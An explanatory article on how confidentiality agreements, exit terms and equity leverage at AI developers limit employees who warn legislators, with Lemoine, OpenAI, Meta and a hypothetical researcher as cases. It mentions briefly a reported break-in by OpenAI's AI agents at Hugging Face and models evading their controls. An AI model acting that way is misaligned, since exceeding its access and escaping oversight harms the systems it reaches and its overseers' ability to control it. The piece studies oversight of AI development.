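# Confidentiality duties and disclosure to legislators: AI employees who raise ethics concerns

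## The conflict, and the Google case that made it known

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually require their employees to sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which they promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. Sometimes an employee comes to believe that a system is dangerous, or that the company is using it wrongly, and wants to tell a legislator, but doing so would break the agreement. No single US law resolves this conflict. Federal and state statutes protect some employees when they disclose certain information to certain recipients, but legislators wrote most of these statutes with other industries in mind.

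The conflict became widely known in June 2022 through Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that one of the company's chatbots could feel. Almost nobody who worked on such systems agreed with him. His case is still useful because within a few months he took his concerns to his managers, people outside the company, Congress, a lawyer and the newspapers, and Google responded to all of this with a single charge, breach of confidentiality.

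### From internal report to dismissal

Lemoine was a senior software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation and had been at the company for about seven years. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), then an internal tool, for discriminatory and hateful speech. LaMDA generated conversation by imitating patterns in a very large body of text. In Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022), Lemoine told the broadcaster NPR that he had asked it about religion out of personal interest, and that one day its replies included the statement that it had a soul.

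In April 2022 he shared the document *Is LaMDA Sentient?* with Google executives. He and an unnamed colleague had headed it "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know", and most of it is an edited transcript of their conversations with LaMDA in March. In the introduction, which was more careful than the headlines that followed, they wrote that they could not settle "definitively at this point" whether the system was sentient, and asked Google to take the question seriously. Their argument concerned how one ought to treat a possible person, and they did not accuse Google of breaking any law.

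Two Google executives, vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and head of responsible innovation Jen Gennai, rejected Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, according to Prater (2022) in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*. Deccan Herald's *Google sidelines engineer who claims its LaMDA AI is sentient* reports that Lemoine also went above them to Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, and wanted the company to seek LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concern and told him the evidence went against it. According to Lemoine, quoted in The Hill's *Google engineer who said AI is sentient placed on leave*, his managers refused to escalate the matter and a vice president "literally laughed in my face", after which he sought "a minimal amount of outside consultation".

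The confidentiality problem began with that consultation. According to IT World Canada's *Google AI engineer put on leave for violating privacy policy*, Lemoine wrote on his blog that he had voluntarily given Google a list of the people he had talked to, several of whom worked for the US government. He also spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about activities at Google that he considered unethical. The press accounts place that conversation before his suspension but give no date.

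Lemoine said that the day before his suspension he gave a US senator's office documents that he claimed contained evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology. Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic, after he claimed company's AI system* (2022) reports that Google placed him on paid leave on Monday 6 June, so by his account he handed over the documents on Sunday 5 June. Before his leave began, he sent a message headed "LaMDA is sentient" to an internal mailing list of about 200 people. The Washington Post published its interview with him on Saturday 11 June.

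The Irish Times' *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient* (2022) reports that Lemoine published the transcript of his conversations before going on leave, while the BBC's *Blake Lemoine* (2022) reports that he published it afterwards. The dates fit the BBC's account better, since the leave began on the Monday and the public row broke out the following weekend.

Kantrowitz (2022) reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* that Google dismissed Lemoine on Friday 22 July 2022, and that he revealed this himself a few hours later while recording a podcast. According to Computing's *Google fires engineer who said company's AI is sentient*, the company dismissed him in an email that also requested a video call, and apparently refused to let him bring a third party to the meeting. Lemoine said he was discussing his options with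 lawyers.

### Google's reasons and Lemoine's account

Google's human resources department gave a breach of the confidentiality policy as the reason for the engineer's leave, but sources differ on which act breached it. BusinessTech's *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient* (2022) refers to his sharing confidential information about the project with third parties. According to The Irish Times, Google said he had published the LaMDA conversations online, but this cannot explain the June suspension if he published them later. Kahn's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (2022) gives the longest list. It reports that Google cited both a leak of confidential information and a series of provocative actions, including trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot and talking with members of the House Judiciary Committee.

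If Kahn's version is accurate, Google counted a conversation with Congress among its reasons for suspending an employee. That would come close to admitting a violation if a statute forbade punishing employees for such conversations, but it would be an ordinary personnel decision if no such statute applied. However, it is not certain that the list of reasons came from Google. The Irish Times describes the same items as moves that Lemoine "reportedly" made, and attributes them to a newspaper. Google told The Hill only that the suspension was "a longstanding, private personnel matter".

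Google's explanation in July was firmer. In the full statement, published in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, the company called the sentience claim "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews. It regretted that Lemoine "still chose to persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", including the duty to safeguard product information. The statement does not mention Congress. By then Google had a much stronger confidentiality case than in early June, because Lemoine had since given interviews and published the transcript online.

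Lemoine denied that he had given away anything belonging to Google. When he linked to the transcript, he wrote that the company might call this sharing proprietary property, but he called it "sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers". He titled a blog post "May be fired soon for doing AI ethics work" and compared himself with Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team whom the company had also dismissed. He also said that human resources staff had discriminated against him for his belief in LaMDA, which he described as religious. According to Lemoine, they had asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist, and the company had suggested that he take mental health leave.

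Google suspended Lemoine on a Monday, the day after he delivered material to a senator's office. The timing looks bad for Google, and lawyers for dismissed employees rely heavily on such timing. But an employer can retaliate only for something it knows about, and none of the press accounts shows that Google knew what he had delivered when it suspended him. The dispute had also run since at least April and may well have been heading for a suspension anyway.

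### What he told legislators, reporters and a lawyer

The senator's office received documents about religious discrimination. The House Judiciary representative heard about allegedly unethical activities, a phrase that could cover nearly anything. Lemoine seems to have raised the sentience claim with legislators too, since Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) lists members of Congress among those on whom he pressed his views. Legislators therefore seem to have heard about both subjects, although roughly speaking, the emphasis was on possible violations of law with them and on the chatbot's sentience with reporters.

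Blake Lemoine told the press that LaMDA was a person, and told the Washington Post that he had reached this conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist. He also published output from an unreleased product, which is the part of his conduct that a confidentiality clause most clearly covers.

Early reports said Lemoine had tried to hire a lawyer for LaMDA. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) gives his later account, in which LaMDA asked for an attorney, Lemoine invited one to his house to converse with it, and LaMDA then "retained" him. Lemoine also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the attorney began making filings, which Google denied. When an employee consults her own lawyer about her own position, the conversation is normally privileged, but Lemoine let an outside lawyer converse with an internal tool on behalf of a client that no court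 recognises.

A judge hearing a case like this would have to consider each disclosure separately. Legal protection for giving documents to the senator's office would not extend to an interview given the following week, and the employer could cite that interview as a lawful reason for dismissal.

### Ethics concerns and reports of illegality

Lemoine's two complaints also differ in kind. His view that Google should obtain a chatbot's consent before experimenting on it is an ethics concern, meaning a belief that a system or practice is wrong or dangerous, whether or not it is illegal. No US statute gave LaMDA interests that Google could violate. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against workers for their religion, so his charge of religious discrimination against the human resources department was a report of illegality, whatever its merits. It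 is less clear whether his charge that Google's *technology* discriminated was also a report of illegality, because a chatbot can be biased against a religion without its maker breaking a law.

Many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegality. The usual standard is reasonable belief, which protects a mistaken report if a reasonable person in the same position could have believed it. Lemoine would have struggled to meet this standard with his claim that LaMDA was sentient. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had conversed with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached his conclusion, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts". In Lemoine's defence, one could cite Kahn's example of OpenAI's chief scientist, who had written a few months earlier that large language models "may be slightly conscious". But this argument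 hardly matters to the legal question, because even a reasonable belief that LaMDA was sentient would have been a belief about something lawful.

Some statutes also cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Lemoine's sentience claim would not have qualified, because he feared harm to LaMDA, not to the public. A much better fit would be a concern that a model could help someone make a weapon, or could evade the people supposed to control it.

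### Legislators, committees, staff and regulators

IT World Canada reports that Lemoine talked to "a representative" of the House Judiciary Committee, while Kahn writes that he talked to its "members". The difference could matter because a statute that protects disclosures to a member of Congress might not protect a conversation with someone the member employs.

A legislator acting alone can write letters, ask questions and introduce bills, but she cannot compel a company to answer. A committee is a group of legislators assigned to a subject by their chamber, and it can issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. Its staff do most of the reading and interviewing, so an employee who "goes to the Senate" usually talks to them. A regulator belongs to the executive branch and enforces existing law, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission does with religious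 discrimination at work.

A more recent dispute, at Meta, shows how many of these listeners a single disclosure can reach. Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the company in July 2026 about two researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, whose lawyers allege that Meta dismissed them for cooperating with Congress. In May 2025 they and four former colleagues had given the committee and Senator Marsha Blackburn's office declarations and internal documents about risks to children on Meta's products. Two of the six testified before a subcommittee that September. DeFriez and Sevedge stayed anonymous and kept supplying information to congressional staff, including staff in Grassley's office.

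The letter also suggests that a senator can ask a company for answers but may not get them. Grassley set a deadline of 5 August and complained that Meta had still not fully answered the questions he had sent in April 2025. A disclosure to a committee may also become public. The committee published the declarations, and the lawyers say that Meta could work out who had written them from the details they contained, the titles of the documents and its records of which employees had opened which files. They report that Meta told DeFriez a reorganisation had eliminated his role. The reason they describe has nothing to do with any disclosure, so the dispute is over whether it is true. In Google's case, the dispute is over whether the law allows an employer to punish a breach of confidentiality, which Google openly gave as its reason.

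An employee with an ethics concern has little reason to choose a regulator over a legislature. A regulator can only enforce existing statutes, whereas a legislature can change them, so the legislature is the natural place to report a danger that the law has missed. But a whistleblower law that covers only reports of illegality does not protect an employee who reports such a danger.

### Immunity, bans on retaliation, and void contract terms

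A company that objects to a disclosure can sue or dismiss the employee. If she has not yet spoken, it can also remind her of the confidentiality agreement she signed, which may be enough to keep her silent. The law offers a separate protection against each of these actions.

Immunity means that an employee is not liable for a disclosure, so the company's claim fails whether or not the information was secret. The claim might be for breach of contract or for misuse of a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An immunity that covers trade secret claims might not cover contract claims. Immunity also does not stop the company from firing her. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means that the employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

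She needs an anti-retaliation law to keep her job or get compensation for losing it. Such a law forbids employers to punish workers for protected disclosures and provides remedies, such as reinstatement or back pay, if they do. A disclosure is protected only if the statute covers its subject, its recipient and the person making it. Someone who works in an industry the statute leaves out is therefore unprotected, even if the other two conditions are met. Winning under an anti-retaliation law does not necessarily end a lawsuit over the documents she took with her.

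Other rules void the contract term itself, to the extent that it would stop an employee from making certain reports. These rules help mostly before anyone has disclosed anything, because a company that cannot enforce the clause has less to threaten employees with. Even so, trade secret law binds an employee whether or not she has signed a contract, and an employer can dismiss at-will staff who have broken no agreement.

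Google acted against Lemoine mainly by firing him, so immunity from suit would have helped him little. He would have needed an anti-retaliation law that covered private-sector technology workers who go to a senator's office about discrimination, and he would have had to link that visit to his firing despite the month of interviews in between. Some statutes use the contributing factor test, under which a worker need only show that the disclosure played some part in the punishment, while others use tests that require much more.

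### A researcher in San Francisco

An invented case is in one way a better test of these rules than Lemoine's, because so few people thought he had anything to warn about. Suppose a safety researcher, Dana, works for a privately held AI developer in San Francisco. An internal test shows one of the company's models behaving dangerously. She has signed a confidentiality agreement and cannot name any law that the model's behaviour, or the company's handling of it, has broken. She writes a summary of the test and sends it to the staff of a Senate committee.

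Small changes to these facts could change the result. If her employer's shares traded on a stock exchange, she might be able to use federal laws that protect people who report fraud on investors. Because she works in San Francisco, she can look to California law as well as federal law. She wrote to committee staff rather than to a senator or a regulator, so it matters which recipients each statute covers. She sent a summary and copied no files, which avoids some arguments about taking documents, but a summary can reveal a trade secret too.

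Unlike Lemoine, she has not spoken to a reporter, and her employer cannot point to some other leak as the real reason for dismissing her. She is in a weaker position than the two Meta researchers in one respect, because they could tie part of their complaint to a federal law on children's online privacy, while she can point only to the danger itself. She could have been morally right to send the summary even if no statute protects her. But her employer's lawyers would start with the papers she signed when she took the job.

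## How AI developers bind employees to secrecy

Dana probably took on most of her secrecy duties in her first week, when she signed her employment papers. The broadest of these, the confidentiality agreement, typically covers all non-public information she learns through her work, even if nobody has marked it secret. That includes the results of internal safety tests and almost anything else specific enough to interest a legislator. The agreement also continues after she leaves, often until the information becomes public by some other route.

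If the company sues over a breach, a court may award damages for the resulting loss or issue an injunction ordering the employee to stop disclosing. Once committee staff have read a summary, an injunction would come too late, and the company would struggle to prove that it lost money because Senate aides learned about a test. The company can dismiss the employee more quickly, without going to court.

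### Internal policies and trade secret law

Company policies set detailed rules, such as who may open which files and who may talk to outsiders. An employer can usually rewrite them without asking anyone to sign again. They apply only to current employees, and the penalty for breaking them is discipline or dismissal. Google cited policies of this kind when it fired Lemoine.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but it has not disclosed the specific reasons. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had asked METR,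 an outside evaluator, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' joint letter also says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An outsider cannot tell from this evidence whether the three broke a sensible rule or OpenAI went looking for a rule they had broken. But if Korbak's account is right, it is bad news for Dana, because he lost his job over how he talked to outsiders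 he had permission to talk to, and she had no permission at all.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and similar state laws let a company sue someone who discloses a trade secret that she had a duty to keep, with or without a contract. The duty lasts as long as the information stays secret and valuable. The remedies can be heavier than for a breach of contract. If the disclosure was wilful and malicious, a federal court can award additional damages of up to twice the ordinary amount, and some thefts of trade secrets are crimes.

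Trade secret law covers less than a typical confidentiality agreement, since an owner's wish to keep information quiet does not by itself make it a trade secret. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, are a clear example of a trade secret. Dana's test result is a harder case. The result would have some economic value if a competitor could learn from it which training method to avoid, but the company may mostly want to avoid embarrassment. Federal law also grants immunity for some confidential disclosures of trade secrets to government officials, though the immunity has limits that matter to her.

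### Non-disparagement clauses, exit agreements and arbitration

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. An employee can break it using only public facts. It lasts as long as the contract provides, which can be for life. A company that paid for the promise may try to recover the payment as well as sue for damages.

A California law in force since 2022 limits these clauses. It requires a non-disparagement clause in an exit agreement to come with a statement that the employee may still disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The law would help someone like Lemoine with his complaint of religious discrimination, but it does little for a person who thinks a lawful product is dangerous.

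Companies often obtain a promise of secrecy when an employee leaves. In an exit agreement, the employee normally receives severance pay in return for promising silence and signing a release, which gives up her right to sue over what happened while she worked there. The release may harm a whistleblower more than the promise of silence does, because it can eliminate her retaliation claim before she has filed it. GAO reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, will not approve a settlement that stops a worker from reporting to the government. But OSHA sees only settlements of complaints filed with it, and most people who sign an exit agreement have filed none.

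An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It does not forbid Dana from disclosing information, but if she sued over her dismissal, the company could ask the judge to send the case to arbitration. The hearing would be private, and colleagues with the same complaint might never hear of it. The clause still applies after she leaves, since it is mainly used in disputes about how a job ended. Some federal whistleblower laws forbid employers to force retaliation claims into arbitration, but those laws don't cover every employee.

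### Why unlisted shares give the company leverage

AI developers pay a large part of their employees' compensation in shares or share options. The shares vest over time, meaning employees earn them in instalments, and most people in the industry regard vested shares as theirs, like last year's salary. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, though the distribution is presumably very uneven.

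Employees of a public company can sell vested shares through a broker without asking their employer. Employees of a private company usually have to wait until the company arranges a tender offer, in which it or investors it has chosen buy shares from staff. OpenAI ran one worth $1.5 billion in 2024 and another worth $6.6 billion in October 2025. According to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. The same report describes company-run offers as the main way for employees to turn equity into cash before a listing, although some also sell privately.

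A company that controls share sales and who can take part in them can punish a former employee without taking any of her shares. She would still own equity worth millions on paper but be unable to spend any of it. She might even lose money, because, according to 金融界, options and restricted shares can create tax and cash-flow problems for staff when a company stays private for a long time.

A stock market listing removes much of this leverage. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes billions of insiders' shares that remain locked up, but a lock-up normally expires on a schedule, and a company cannot easily extend it to punish one person. The company can still threaten unvested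 shares, which an employee generally loses when her employment ends for any reason.

OpenAI was still private in August. According to 财联社's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026), it had filed confidentially for a listing in June, but there was no public date and there was talk of a delay until 2027. Dana's employer is also private, so she has to assume that it will decide when, and perhaps whether, she can sell her shares.

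### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. OpenAI wanted him to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause. He refused, expecting to lose his equity, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing preserved his right to criticise the company, but he still could not talk about everything because his original confidentiality agreement remained in force.

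On 17 May the news site Vox revealed the terms of the exit agreement. Futurism quotes the central passage, which says that former employees could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. Severance agreements usually offer an employee something new in exchange for silence, whereas OpenAI was offering to let people keep what they had already earned. The California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called the threat "egregious and unusual".

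OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. But a few days later Gizmodo reported that, according to leaked documents, he and other senior executives had signed papers putting departing employees' equity at risk. Altman's signature was on the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held the equity. These let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who could take part in tender offers.

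A signature does not prove that the signer read every clause. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Not everyone believed this. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees had asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and one of them told the court that Sam Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew.

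The leaked papers also show how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. At least two had seven days to accept a long and complex agreement. When one asked for another week, a company representative refused. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A third found a lawyer and still declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his shares and told him instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity could be true and still offer little reassurance to someone excluded from those offers.

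According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), OpenAI told former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms, except in mutual clauses, where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes the release as covering a majority of past employees.

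Kokotajlo's shares were apparently safe after all. OpenAI also said that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not promise this. The duty of confidentiality stayed in place, so a former employee could now say that OpenAI was reckless but might still have been unable to give the evidence.

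### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account while governments do not effectively oversee them. They considered ordinary whistleblower protections inadequate because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

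Seven of the letter's thirteen signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known researchers, endorsed the letter.

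It asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with any of these recipients or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
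4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle directly addressed what OpenAI had done. The fourth was the most ambitious, but the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it first, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

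None of the four principles mentions legislators. The second might have covered Dana if she had gone to a regulator, and the fourth if she had gone public with her evidence after other channels failed, but neither clearly covers a confidential warning to a legislature. Someone could argue that a freedom to tell the public includes a freedom to tell a senator, though Dana wrote to committee staff precisely because she did not want to tell everyone.

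Some companies later put parts of this into policy. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that no other leading developer had yet published a full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic made a narrower commitment in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. The company promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about it. This promise closely follows the first principle, but it covers only criticism and does not release anyone from a duty to keep test results confidential.

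An employee reading a confidentiality policy should check who it allows them to report to. Companies commonly state that nothing in their agreements prevents a report to a "government agency". That term clearly covers a regulator, but US administrative law defines "agency" to exclude Congress, so a company's lawyers could argue that it doesn't cover a Senate committee. A policy that names legislators, or at least refers to the government as a whole, would remove the doubt.

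### The rule against silencing agreements

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements had required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the awards that the SEC pays to informants. They asked the SEC to investigate and fine the company. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

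SEC Rule 21F-17 allowed them to complain about the text of a contract without showing that OpenAI had punished anyone. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report. The SEC has also penalised companies simply for having employees sign restrictive terms.

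GAO counts 32 enforcement actions over efforts to impede reporting between the start of the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2011 and November 2024. Eleven came in fiscal year 2024, more than in any other year. The largest penalty was $18 million, which J.P. Morgan Securities paid in January 2024 over agreements with its clients, not its employees. In September 2023, the hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements it made its employees sign. That same month, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over its exit agreements, so the rule against impeding reporting also covers AI developers that are not publicly traded. Penalties of this size may not deter an AI developer, however, since OpenAI's share buyback in August 2026 was nearly 400 times the largest one.

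The rule protects communication with the SEC but not with Congress, and it concerns violations of securities law, while Dana is worried about a dangerous model. Her employer could comply in full by adding a sentence to its confidentiality agreement saying that she may always contact the SEC, and the rest of the agreement would still restrict what she tells senators. The rule would cover her if she believed that the company had misled its investors about the test and told the SEC so, but it still would not cover a warning to Congress about the model. A penalty would not get her job back either, since SEC officials told GAO that they cannot reverse a firing. A pending federal proposal would extend the rule's approach to AI.

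### Unenforceable agreements still deter

Courts will probably not enforce many of the broadest agreements, at least against people who report wrongdoing to the government. But most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage disclosures. They explained that even an unenforceable agreement can do this, because the employees who signed it may not know it is unenforceable. Some added that the cost of a lawyer or the fear of a long legal battle is enough to deter people.

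This evidence is weaker than it sounds. GAO chose the six organisations it spoke to by judgement and referral, and several kinds of organisation that advise whistleblowers have reason to think badly of these agreements. Nobody measured how many people stayed silent. But GAO also interviewed officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. They said some potential witnesses had refused to cooperate, or had limited what they said, because of an agreement they had signed. Others talked to the FTC only after notifying the company under investigation, as some agreements require, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. These people acted as though they were bound, even though the FTC has said publicly that agreements which impede its investigations are unenforceable.

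The deterrent is probably stronger at an AI developer. If Dana wrongly guesses that a clause is unenforceable, she could lose shares worth more than she would otherwise earn in decades. Even if she is right, proving it might take years of litigation. The specialists also mentioned blacklisting, in which a whistleblower cannot find work elsewhere in her field. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a safety researcher known for talking to Congress does not have many other places to apply.

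### What employers have good reason to protect

AI developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A new training method can cost a great deal to develop, and a competitor who learned it from a departing employee would get it almost free. Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the thief would have the model without paying to train it and could try to remove its safeguards. Employees may also have access to users' private conversations, and those users never agreed to let an employee with an ethics concern share them with legislators.

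Hazardous findings are the most awkward to disclose. If Dana's test showed that the model could help someone build a weapon, a complete account of the test might contain the instructions. A description of how a system evaded its controls could help other people get around the same controls. Committee offices handle many documents and do not always keep them private. The Senate Judiciary Committee, for example, published the two Meta researchers' declarations.

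These reasons justify strict control of weights, user data and dangerous technical detail, but not a lifelong ban on criticism, since criticism based on public facts reveals nothing to a thief or a competitor. GAO notes that companies also use these agreements to protect their reputation. That is a real interest, but a weak reason to keep a legislature from learning about a danger.

A disclosure can often leave out the dangerous part of a hazardous finding. In late August 2026, METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in. Dana's summary could likewise have told the committee what the model did and how the company responded without explaining how to reproduce the behavior. She would still have broken her confidentiality agreement, which almost certainly has no exception for summaries that omit dangerous details.

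## What changes when the listener is a legislature

Dana's confidentiality agreement probably makes no exception for the Senate, and Congress has never passed a general law that adds one for private employees. However, Congress can order people to talk, and a contract doesn't excuse them from obeying. Dana's position therefore depends mainly on whether she volunteered her summary, as is the case so far, or a committee made her hand it over.

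### A conversation with staff, or documents sent unasked

If Dana had only telephoned a committee aide and described the test, she would still have broken her agreement, and the company could have sued her under state contract law. The practical advantage of a phone call is that it leaves little evidence and the aide has no reason to tell the company about it.

She could not count on secrecy, though. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang after checking their personal phones (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

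Talking to Congress also carries a risk that talking to a journalist does not. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to lie in a congressional investigation, even without an oath, with a maximum sentence of five years. The law appears to cover interviews with committee staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members of Congress. It punishes only wilful falsehoods, so Dana would commit no crime if she honestly misread the test.

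Documents are more useful to a committee than a phone call because its staff can check them. They also give the employer better proof of a breach, and perhaps further claims over trade secrets or company property. But once a committee has them, the employer is unlikely to get them back. In the early 1990s Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of its internal files. A Kentucky court ordered him not to disclose them, but copies reached a House subcommittee investigating the industry. The company subpoenaed two members of Congress for the copies, but in 1995 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce the subpoenas.

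The court relied on the Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution, under which members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for their work as legislators. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court extended this protection to aides who help with that work. The clause does not protect the people who supply the information. It protected Senator Mike Gravel, who had read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The government still prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg, who had copied the papers, until a judge threw out the case because of government misconduct. Brown & Williamson likewise remained free to pursue Williams.

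The clause protects Dana no more than it protected Ellsberg or Williams. It would help the committee's staff refuse to tell her employer what she had sent, but it would not stop the employer's lawyers from asking her under oath.

### The public policy defence

If the company sued, Dana would probably argue that enforcing the agreement against her would violate public policy. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, a court should refuse to enforce a term when a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The court considers how strong the policy is, whether refusing would further it, and how serious any misconduct was.

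This defence has worked when secrecy would have hidden a breach of the law. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying company told a landowner that its client's oil well ran under his land. The client sued for breach of confidence and lost. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court stopped a drug company from enforcing settlement terms that barred employees from talking to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about sexual harassment.

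Dana's argument is weaker because she cannot name a law that anyone broke. In *W. R. Grace v. Rubber Workers*, a 1983 labour case, the Supreme Court held that a public policy must be "well defined and dominant", and that judges must find it in laws and precedents, not in "general considerations of supposed public interests". A researcher's belief that senators ought to know about a dangerous model seems very close to one of those general considerations.

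Dana can cite a 1912 statute that protects the right of federal employees to give information to Congress. She is not a federal employee, but the statute shows that Congress values such information. She can also cite *Watkins v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court said all citizens have a duty to cooperate with Congress when it seeks the facts it needs to legislate. Her employer would reply that a committee had summoned Watkins, whereas nobody had asked Dana for anything.

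Courts have rarely had to choose between these arguments, probably because companies rarely sue people for talking to Congress. A lawyer could therefore tell Dana that she has a respectable defence but couldn't promise that she would win. What she disclosed would also matter, since a short summary sent only to committee staff is much easier to defend than thousands of copied files.

Since she lives in California, she could also invoke the state's privilege for statements made in legislative proceedings, which defeats most claims for defamation and similar wrongs. But California courts have let some claims for breach of a confidentiality agreement go ahead despite the same statute's protection for statements in court, so the privilege might not help her much.

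### Briefings and testimony by invitation

A committee's invitation to brief its staff or testify at a hearing strengthens an employee's public policy argument, because the committee has asked her for facts. But she is free to decline, so the confidentiality agreement still applies. A briefing is normally private, but if she testifies at a public hearing, her employer learns exactly what she disclosed and can use the transcript as evidence.

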